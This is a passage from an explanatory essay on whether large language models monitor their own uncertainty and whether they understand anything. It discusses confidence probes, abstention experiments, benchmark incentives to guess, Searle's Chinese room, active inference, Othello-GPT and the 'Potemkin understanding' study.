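The researchers also showed each model its earlier answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. These stated ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped to predict abstention in all four models. The two measures were weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models have an evaluative signal partly separate from the one behind their answers, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order account of human confidence, but say that the results do not prove it. Alternatively, the model may process the question again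 when it gives the rating, which would make it more like a post-decisional system, which detects mistakes by taking a second reading.

### What models say about their confidence

Chatbot users usually see words, not token probabilities, so it matters whether the words reflect anything inside the model. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find token probabilities more informative than stated confidence. Models also seem unlikely to express doubt, possibly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

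Some models have trouble choosing the right words to express uncertainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave models short stories. In one example, a toy is in one of three boxes. It "may" be in the blue box if the story rules out one of the other boxes, and "has to" be there if the story rules out both. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right word 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and models about ten times larger did so 80% to 95% of the time. They were more accurate when "has to" was right than when "may" was, so their mistakes tended to overstate certainty. These were open models from 2024, and current ones may do better.

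Training can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether they were right. Afterwards it was much more informative, tracking accuracy on questions like those in the training data but the consistency of the model's answers on less familiar ones. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question would therefore report high confidence, a limitation shared by semantic entropy.

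Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly, for example by subtracting from the reward the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if its stated probability is 70%, and 0.30 if it is 100%. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding accurate confidence during reinforcement learning consistently makes models' expressions of uncertainty more faithful.

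But even well-calibrated statements of confidence don't have to come from self-monitoring. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that rules of thumb can make confidence match accuracy in both people and models. A model might learn that it usually gets questions about obscure dates wrong, and state low confidence on all of them. An outsider with a record of the model's past errors could assign the same low confidence to those questions.

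Introspection experiments are designed to exclude this explanation by testing for knowledge that an outsider would lack. Steyvers and Peters describe a study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted another model's. In a study by Betley and colleagues, models could describe habits they had picked up in training, even though the training data never described those habits. These results suggest that models have some access to facts about themselves. The results are weaker evidence of monitoring, because a model may be able to predict its own answer just by working it out and reporting it.

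### Reasoning and backtracking

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and sometimes correct themselves. Gamal Eldin considers this the strongest objection to the claim that their uncertainty regulates nothing. When a model writes that an earlier step looks wrong, those words become part of the text it uses to predict every later token. A doubt can then lead to a new calculation, a search or a different answer. The model also uses more energy if it reasons for longer on hard problems, although each operation uses the same amount.

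Backtracking is useful evidence only if it depends on the model's errors. A model could learn to write "wait" at regular intervals because the reasoning in its training data contained the word. Researchers would need to compare how often the model backtracks after correct and incorrect steps, and then alter the internal signal that seems to trigger backtracking, as Kumaran and colleagues tried to do for abstention.

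*Metacognition in LLMs* describes research in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones had the same effect on confidence.

### Why models guess

A language model could represent its uncertainty perfectly and still produce confident falsehoods, which critics often treat as proof that it has no representation of uncertainty. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities accurately represent its uncertainty, but if the program then picks a date at random and prints it, the answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves more generally that models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under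 ideal conditions.

Such a model could still be trained to say "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, so a model scores best if it never abstains. If two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and one guesses the rest with a 25% success rate while the other abstains, the first scores 70 and the second 60.

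Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want the tests that dominate public rankings to add such penalties, because adding a few separate tests for falsehoods would leave the main incentive to guess in place. Their argument explains why a model might not act on a usable signal of its uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that any particular model has one.

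One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A low rate shows that the model usually abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, but it may also abstain when it would have been right. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The measure also doesn't show calibration, because it doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

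The steering experiment on Gemma shows that a model's guessing rate can change a lot without much change in how well it distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. When the researchers pushed Gemma towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions, and 59.2% of those answers were right. When they pushed it towards high confidence, it answered 93%, and 53.7% were right. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it either got wrong or declined, rose from about 17% to 86%. Researchers would have to make two models answer the questions they declined, and count how many each got right, to find out whether one is better at making this distinction or just has a stricter threshold for answering.

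### Is monitoring structurally impossible?

Some critics think no such experiment could reveal genuine monitoring. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, a model that says "I'm not sure" is only producing a likely phrase, because nothing in its architecture tracks uncertainty or error. They add that people can withhold judgement, while a language model must always produce an output.

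They are right that the phrase alone proves nothing, and the near-zero correlation between stated confidence and accuracy before training supports them. But the argument from architecture is weak, because nothing in a transformer's design encodes French grammar either, and models learn it in training. Whether training also produces a signal of uncertainty is an empirical question, and the probes and the abstention experiments are evidence that it does. The point about output is wrong because producing a token is not the same as giving an answer. A model that must produce something can produce "I don't know", just as GPT-4o could choose the fifth option.

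A published reply to Quattrociocchi and his co-authors goes further and denies any difference in kind between people and AI systems. It argues that every finite reasoner has to act on uncertain evidence and so needs a way to turn confidence into behaviour, such as answering only when confidence is above a threshold. People learn to do this from the consequences of their actions and AI systems learn it from statistical patterns, so on this view they differ only in how well they are calibrated. The reply relies on formal protocols under which AI systems suspend judgement. But if the protocol supplies the threshold, the result may show only that a model and a protocol can monitor uncertainty together. The experiment on GPT-4o is better evidence, because the model abstained selectively without an outside program reading its confidence.

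The reply also leaves out a difference in how long corrections last, which calibration doesn't measure. If a user corrects a chatbot about Vänern, the chatbot can use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so unless its developer has given it a lasting memory or retrains it, it is just as likely to make the same mistake with the next user.

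## Understanding, and whether large language models have it

According to premise 5, a system understands something only if it can judge its own model of that thing. Whether this is true depends on what understanding is, and people who disagree about language models often mean different things by "understanding".

### What understanding could consist of

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), illustrate the problem with two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of distances for particular times, and EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

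On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do. A scientist who cared only about this test would say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But if the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that includes new cases therefore favours EQUATION. A model-based account, on which understanding is what a system has inside it, also favours EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

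Some people add requirements to these accounts. An etiological requirement concerns the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and conversations with a different patient, Alex B., would have left it in the same internal state. Anyone who thinks it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on its history. A phenomenological requirement concerns experience, for example that nobody understands grief without having felt something like it. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts, but they recommend that anyone who claims that a system understands something should specify the account, the system and the subject.

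Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. James Woodward explains this as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Others emphasise making predictions, solving problems or evaluating competing explanations. Evaluating explanations comes closest to premise 5, but a student can compare two explanations of rain without having a view about how reliable their own beliefs are. Neither the model-based nor the ability-based account makes judging one's own model a general condition of understanding.

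### An agent that explains its own moves

*Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021) defines machine understanding more narrowly, as a system's ability to infer why it acted and to communicate the reason when asked.

One simulation puts an agent in a T-shaped maze, with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the third arm that shows which. The agent initially gives each side a 50% chance, so it has a reason to visit the cue before choosing. Afterwards, it is asked to explain its first or second move. If it went to the cue first, it replies in words that it explored the cue because it did not know where the reward was.

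To produce this answer, the agent uses a model with two levels. The lower level handles the maze and the words, and the higher level tracks the stage of the task and the moves the agent made. The agent infers an explanation from its moves much as it would infer a hidden cause from an observation. Parr and Pezzulo describe such explanations as confabulation that evidence constrains to varying degrees. Hearing its own explanation can make the agent more confident that it acted as it said.

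The agent's uncertainty influences its first move. But the agent says it "did not know" because its higher level holds the belief that it visited the cue, and the designers linked those words to that visit. An agent that went to the cue out of habit would presumably give the same answer. A system can therefore describe its earlier ignorance correctly without consulting any record of it, which is a reason to be cautious about chatbots' explanations of their own answers.

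This definition doesn't support premise 5 either. It requires a system to explain its choices, but not to assess how good its model is.

### The constant forecaster and the overconfident theorist

The forecaster who gives rain a 34% chance every evening is calibrated. This forecaster can also judge the forecasts accurately, by predicting that their average surprise will be 0.64 nats, but knows only how often it rains in the town and understands very little about rain.

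A second forecaster has a model of weather fronts but can't see whether one is coming, and so also says 34% every evening. The two forecasters will always get the same score, but only the second can work out that the chance of rain would rise to 58% if fronts arrived on 60% of days, or that a wet day probably had a front. Both are equally good at judging their daily forecasts, but the second understands more by Woodward's standard, so accurate self-assessment is not enough for understanding.

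Premise 5 instead claims that understanding requires the ability to judge one's model. An overconfident expert is a better test of that claim. Suppose a meteorologist can explain how fronts produce rain and answer any ordinary question about what would happen if conditions changed, but is 99% sure of forecasts that are right only 80% of the time. This person understands the weather much better than the constant forecaster but is much worse at judging their own forecasts.

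A defender of premise 5 could reply that the theorist can judge the theory but does so badly. But if judging badly is enough, the premise requires very little, and a language model that attached a poorly chosen percentage to each answer might satisfy it.

A weaker requirement is more plausible. Good understanding seems to include some sensitivity to where one's model fails. Someone who used *d* = ½*gt*² for a feather as readily as for a hammer would understand falling objects less well than someone who saw that it doesn't work for feathers.

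The overconfident theorist could still have this sensitivity. Suppose the theorist is 99% sure of forecasts for ordinary days, which are right 90% of the time, and 95% sure of forecasts for thunderstorms, which are right 60% of the time. Both confidence levels are too high, but the theorist is less confident where the theory is less accurate. Discrimination matters more here than calibration, because a colleague could use past results to correct the percentages.

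Even this weaker requirement can't be absolute. Physicists in 1850 understood falling objects, though they did not know that Newton's laws fail at speeds close to that of light. On most accounts understanding comes in degrees, and sensitivity to failure is better treated as deepening it. Part of this sensitivity is more knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that air slows feathers. The rest is the ability to notice that a model may be unreliable in a case nobody has described, which requires an internal state that differs between reliable and unreliable cases. Premise 5 therefore holds only as a claim about how well a system understands, not about whether it understands at all.

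### How the dispute began

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against machine understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room, receiving messages in Chinese and following a book of instructions to find suitable replies. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the replies are.

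A common response is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the person, the book and the room together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Chen and colleagues allow for distributed systems, whose understanding doesn't have to be in any single component, but they don't take a side on the thought experiment.

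Representing uncertainty would not change Searle's verdict on the Chinese room. The instructions could include steps for calculating how likely each reply is to be wrong, and for writing the Chinese for "I'm not sure" when that probability is high. The person in the room could follow these steps without learning what any of the symbols mean.

Ned Block, who also doubts that brains represent probabilities, imagined a machine that produces intelligent conversation by looking up stored replies. His example challenges accounts based only on behaviour. Unlike Searle's argument, it does not count against every program, because a program might do something more sophisticated than looking up replies. Researchers can examine the internal processes of language models to investigate whether they do.

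In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related worry to systems that learn only from text, arguing that they learn the form of language but not its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) illustrates this position with the word "tickle", which people connect to a sensation but a language model connects only to other words.

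One reply is that much of a word's meaning comes from its connections to other concepts. A system that knows how tickling relates to touch, laughter and annoyance might then understand a good deal about it, even if it has never felt a tickle. Another reply is that a word can refer to something through the history of its use. Most people can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they learned his name from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Language models learn from text written by people in that chain. Critics answer that proper reference also requires sensory contact with the world or an intention to communicate.

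Mitchell and Krakauer describe a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing on whether some model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in a non-trivial sense. The researchers were almost evenly divided, with 51% saying yes and 49% saying no. The question was about possible future models, so the result doesn't show how many thought the models of 2022 understood anything.

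Benchmark scores had not settled whether language models understand, because models can score well by using shortcuts. One test presented an argument, for example that a person who stole a car at 17 should not permanently lose the right to vote, and asked which of two statements supported it. BERT, an early language model, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT's performance fell to about the level of guessing.

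Mitchell and Krakauer associate human understanding with compact causal models, which people use to generalise, imagine alternatives, test hypotheses and explain things to others. In 2022, they thought that language models had shown only limited signs of these abilities. They also raised the possibility that a system could achieve the same results through vast numbers of statistical correlations, and that it might be better to call this a different kind of understanding rather than a set of shortcuts.

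### The case for learning through action

The most developed active-inference case against language models is about how they learn. *Generating meaning*, a 2024 article by Pezzulo, Parr, Friston, the philosopher Andy Clark and colleagues, argues that living organisms and generative AI both have generative models but acquire them differently. An organism has to predict and control how its actions will change its sensations, and it continually tests its model by intervening in the world. The article argues that this testing is "essential to the development of genuine understanding". Language models learn passively, so on this view they lack this basis for understanding.

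Intervening can reveal causes that watching does not, as with the bird shadows in Hohwy's closed room. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down and finds that rain becomes no more likely can conclude that the needle's position doesn't cause rain. A learner that only watches the barometer may predict rain just as well without learning this.

According to the article highlights reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposeful interaction gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering", and their later knowledge builds on this. The article suggests that future AI systems might learn affordances, the possibilities for action that their surroundings offer, before or instead of learning passively.

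*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) develops the case with evidence from neuroscience, including the brain's system for navigation. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Some of this organisation exists before the animal has explored anything, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. When rats hold down a lever to change the pitch of a sound, some neurons that respond to places also respond to particular pitches. The brain may therefore reuse its navigation system to organise more abstract knowledge.

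Human language builds on such models. A child can learn what happens to fragile objects by handling them, before learning the word "fragile". Many robots that combine vision, language and action learn in the opposite order, because engineers build them from networks already trained on huge amounts of text. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues suggest that the human order connects words more firmly to the world.

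The evidence shows that humans and other animals learn through action, but not that every system must. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some subjects, such as space. This is more cautious than the claim that action is essential to genuine understanding.

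The barometer example also shows a gap in the argument, because a learner can find out what happens when the needle is pushed by reading a report from someone who pushed it. Text contains many reports of experiments, repairs, accidents and recipes, which describe the results of interventions. Learning from them is passive, because the learner didn't choose the actions, but it isn't learning from observation alone. Acting still has advantages, because a language model can't choose which experiments earlier writers performed, and their reports may leave out details that an experimenter would notice.

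### From action to uncertainty

The case for action offers a possible defence of premise 5. Understanding might require a system to test its model, and choosing good tests requires it to represent its uncertainty, so understanding would require that too. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues support the claim about choosing tests, calling an explicit estimate of a model's own ignorance "essential" for a generative AI system to seek informative experiences.

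The argument from action is weakest in assuming that a system must choose its tests well. A person who tossed a coin to decide whether to push a barometer's needle would still learn that the needle doesn't cause rain. An infant's random movements can likewise reveal what its arms do. A system that represents its uncertainty can learn from fewer tests, but learning efficiently is different from understanding. The argument therefore shows that representing uncertainty is useful for acquiring understanding, but not that it is necessary.

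Understanding is more closely linked to representing uncertainty if it requires that things matter to the system. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, and so make its surroundings meaningful to it. Expected free energy includes the value of resolving uncertainty, so such an agent would have to represent what it does not know. The article also considers the objection that a model of an autonomous agent may not itself be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. Genuine autonomy might require a material body. If so, adding an uncertainty calculation to a language model would not be enough to give it this kind of understanding.

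Friston's own work also allows for more than one kind of understanding. In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, including Friston, write that organisms use generative models to deal with the world, "not (or not solely) to understand it". Some of these models predict the outcomes of actions, while others reconstruct the surroundings in more detail, and they provide different forms of understanding. This makes it harder to use any one feature to separate systems that understand from those that don't.

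### Language models as atypical agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) use active inference to reply to the case for action. They argue that a language model does act, because its outputs affect the world. People follow its plans, publish its text and connect it to other software. Some of the results then appear in the training text of later models.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models in 2023 lacked a tight feedback loop. An animal perceives the effects of its actions almost at once, while developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and most effects of the old model's outputs never reached the new one. They expected the loop to tighten in three ways. Models' published outputs could enter later training data, developers could train models on conversations with users, and eventually a model might learn continuously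 from the responses to its outputs.

The claim that outputs are actions is less convincing on its own. A printed weather forecast also affects the world when people cancel picnics, but the sheet of paper is not an agent. An agent's later behaviour depends on what its earlier behaviour achieved. Kulveit and colleagues largely agree, which is why they emphasise the feedback loop. Their argument implies that a supposed difference in kind is one of degree, which engineers could reduce.

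They also offer a useful explanation of why language models produce falsehoods. They ask the reader to imagine learning about the world only by overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between years, places and speakers. A remark about someone drawing a sword could come from a history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A listener with no fixed point of view might find imaginary worlds as real as the actual one. On this account, a model may know a great deal about possible situations but be unsure which one it is in.

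*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* accepts that language models could not have built a human-like world model on their own, but argues that they may have acquired part of one from people. Human sentences are mostly attempts to describe the world, so a system that learns to produce similar sentences may capture some of the structure behind them. People also learn from others about places they have never visited. Someone who has built a world model through experience can then talk about the world without interacting with it any further.

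*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* cites as evidence a test of predicting the results of neuroscience studies, in which language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. The article infers from such results that similar behaviour in similar environments indicates similar internal models. This inference is risky, because the constant forecaster and the forecaster with a model of fronts behave identically every evening. A wider range of questions would distinguish the two, but the neuroscience test alone can't rule out that the language models used shortcuts. The article sets aside whether a human-like world model amounts to genuine understanding, though it suggests that it probably doesn't.

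### Evidence from inside the networks

A network's internal activity can provide evidence that its behaviour can't. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such evidence to distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that unifies them.

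Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when text in various languages, or an image, referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern was strongest for that particular bridge, so it was not a response to bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude what physical form Claude had, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influenced Claude's answers as well as reflecting its input.

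The evidence that a language model can track a changing situation comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over any opposing discs they trap between their own. One move can change the colour of many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show the current position. The network's training data contained only such lists, without the board or the rules. It still predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

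Researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activity. One set had error rates as low as 1.7%. A later team found that simpler, linear probes worked almost perfectly if they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also altered the network's representation of the board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which is good evidence that it was using the representation.

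Othello-GPT is also a useful test of premise 5. The moves determine the board, so a perfect player has no uncertainty about the position. The network's representation of the board supports correct answers about altered positions, as Woodward's account requires. The experiments don't depend on finding any estimate of how reliable that representation is. Anyone who accepts that Othello-GPT understands the board to some degree therefore has a reason to reject the strict version of premise 5.

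But near the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board and more on simpler rules. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models may have sophisticated internal models and still use shortcuts when these predict the next token just as well. They also warn against generalising from Othello, which has fixed rules and no hidden information, to the wider world. Chen and colleagues give the contrasting example of a network trained on taxi journeys, which predicted routes well although its implied map of the city contained impossible streets.

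For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall at the same time, as would happen if it had replaced stored answers with a compact rule. Such a rule has the same advantage over stored answers that EQUATION has over LOOK-UP.

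### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use the concepts they explain. The paper argues that a few good exam questions can reveal whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in fairly predictable ways. Someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in similar ways. A model that can answer them correctly while misunderstanding the concept in a way no person would has what the paper calls Potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

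Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then asked the models to decide whether examples fitted a concept they had defined correctly, to produce new examples, and to edit existing ones. In a separate test, they asked each model whether its own examples fitted the concept. The table shows how often the models gave wrong answers and how often they disagreed with their own examples. Guessing would give 50% in the classification and disagreement columns.

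| Model | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors | Disagreement with own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

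Mancoridis and colleagues report classification and disagreement on a scale where 1 means chance, so their published figures for those columns are twice as large as the ones here. The errors are still frequent for models that could define the concepts. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then failed to produce the rhymes. When asked, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

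The researchers also looked at just the cases in which a model had correctly defined a concept and classified several examples. This was only slightly better than a correct definition alone at predicting whether the model would classify ten more examples correctly.

These results are good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly without being able to use it. They are weaker evidence that people would not fail in the same way. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give the full test to a comparison group of people. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it. Some labels may also be debatable, since experts had to decide whether posts on an internet forum showed particular psychological biases.

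A high disagreement score can indicate confusion or some ability to detect errors, and a low one can indicate good understanding or a stable misunderstanding. If a model writes a bad rhyme and later correctly says that it doesn't rhyme, this counts as disagreement, although the model has noticed its own mistake. A model that made the same mistake both times would count as consistent. Gemini-2.0 rarely disagreed with its own examples, but 41% of the examples it generated in the main test were wrong.

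Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. When a model answered a question correctly, they asked it to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. They asked for some deliberately wrong answers so that a model could not do well by approving everything. The grades conflicted with the expected result about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. Such a conflict reveals an error, but the error could be a slip in following a family tree rather than a mistaken idea of what cousins are.

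All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The automatic test also included o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. It contradicted its own examples only 1.5% of the time, but its grades conflicted with the expected result about 33% of the time. A fair update would give current models and people the same new examples and record which of their own errors they identified.

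The findings about the networks' internals are compatible with these failures. Beckmann and Queloz argue that one model can contain many different mechanisms, and that researchers should ask which of them it uses for a given task. A model might define a rhyme scheme by recalling standard descriptions, but need a different mechanism to choose words that rhyme. A model may have a good representation and not use it every time it should, so a failure on one task doesn't show that the representation is missing.

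### What "passive" still describes

In the 2026 article on grounded world models, "passive" means that someone other than the learner selects the training data. Much of language models' training is still passive in this sense, since developers assemble most of the text before training begins. But developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and adjusting their weights according to the results, so some of the training data depend on what the model did.

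After training, a model working as an agent can run a program, read the error message and change the program. It can also search for information or ask a user what an instruction means. Suppose an agent assumes that a file lists temperatures in Celsius, finds a noon temperature of 68 degrees, and checks the documentation. It has acted, observed a result and tested an assumption, so "passive" no longer describes it well, even if it has no body.

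But the agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it may make the same assumption next week, like the chatbot that a user corrected about Vänern. This limits how much it can learn from experience, but does not show that it fails to understand the file in the meantime. People with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and correct a misunderstanding, even if they will not remember it the next day.

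Someone who argues that understanding depends on action could reply that this activity comes too late. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues say that testing a model through action is essential to developing understanding, so acting after training may not make up for passive learning beforehand. This reply could mean that action is the only practical way to acquire certain abilities or internal models, in which case tests of the finished system should show what is missing. It could also mean that understanding requires the right history, even if the finished system lacks nothing.

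Suppose a robot learned through years of action, and engineers then copied its complete internal organisation into a second robot with an identical body. On an etiological account, the copy might not understand what it had never encountered. If action is only a practical route to understanding, the copy would understand as much as the original. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* similarly argues that one system can acquire a world model that another built. No experiment on the two robots could settle this disagreement, because they would behave the same way.

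### What uncertainty adds to the dispute

The uncertainty argument raises the question of whether a model can tell where its understanding ends, which both sides could investigate. Researchers could measure this with a small change to the Potemkin test, by recording the model's confidence on each example before it learns whether its answer was right and by letting it decline to answer.

Suppose two models each define a concept correctly and misclassify 27 out of 100 examples. One has low confidence on 25 of its errors and on only five of its correct answers. The other is equally confident throughout. The test as it stands would give them the same score, but the first model is much better at identifying where it can apply the concept. It would behave like someone who partly understands the concept and knows which cases are difficult. The second model would be as likely to mislead itself as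 its users, for example by building further work on a misclassified case.

Low confidence might still reflect a rule of thumb, such as that long examples are often difficult, rather than the limits of the model's grasp of the concept. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare examples with similar wording and difficulty, then alter the confidence signal, as in the experiment on Gemma. They could also test whether any such signal in Othello-GPT changes near the end of a game, when the network stops relying on its representation of the board.

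On an ability-based account, a good result would be direct evidence of deeper understanding, since recognising where a concept applies is part of using it well. On a model-based account, the result would matter if the signal belonged to the model's representation of the subject. Objections based purely on how the model learned would remain, because the result would not change that history. Searle's objection would also remain, as would the view that understanding requires conscious experience. Even perfect knowledge of when it was likely to be wrong would not show that a system had conscious experience, or that it needed such experience to understand.
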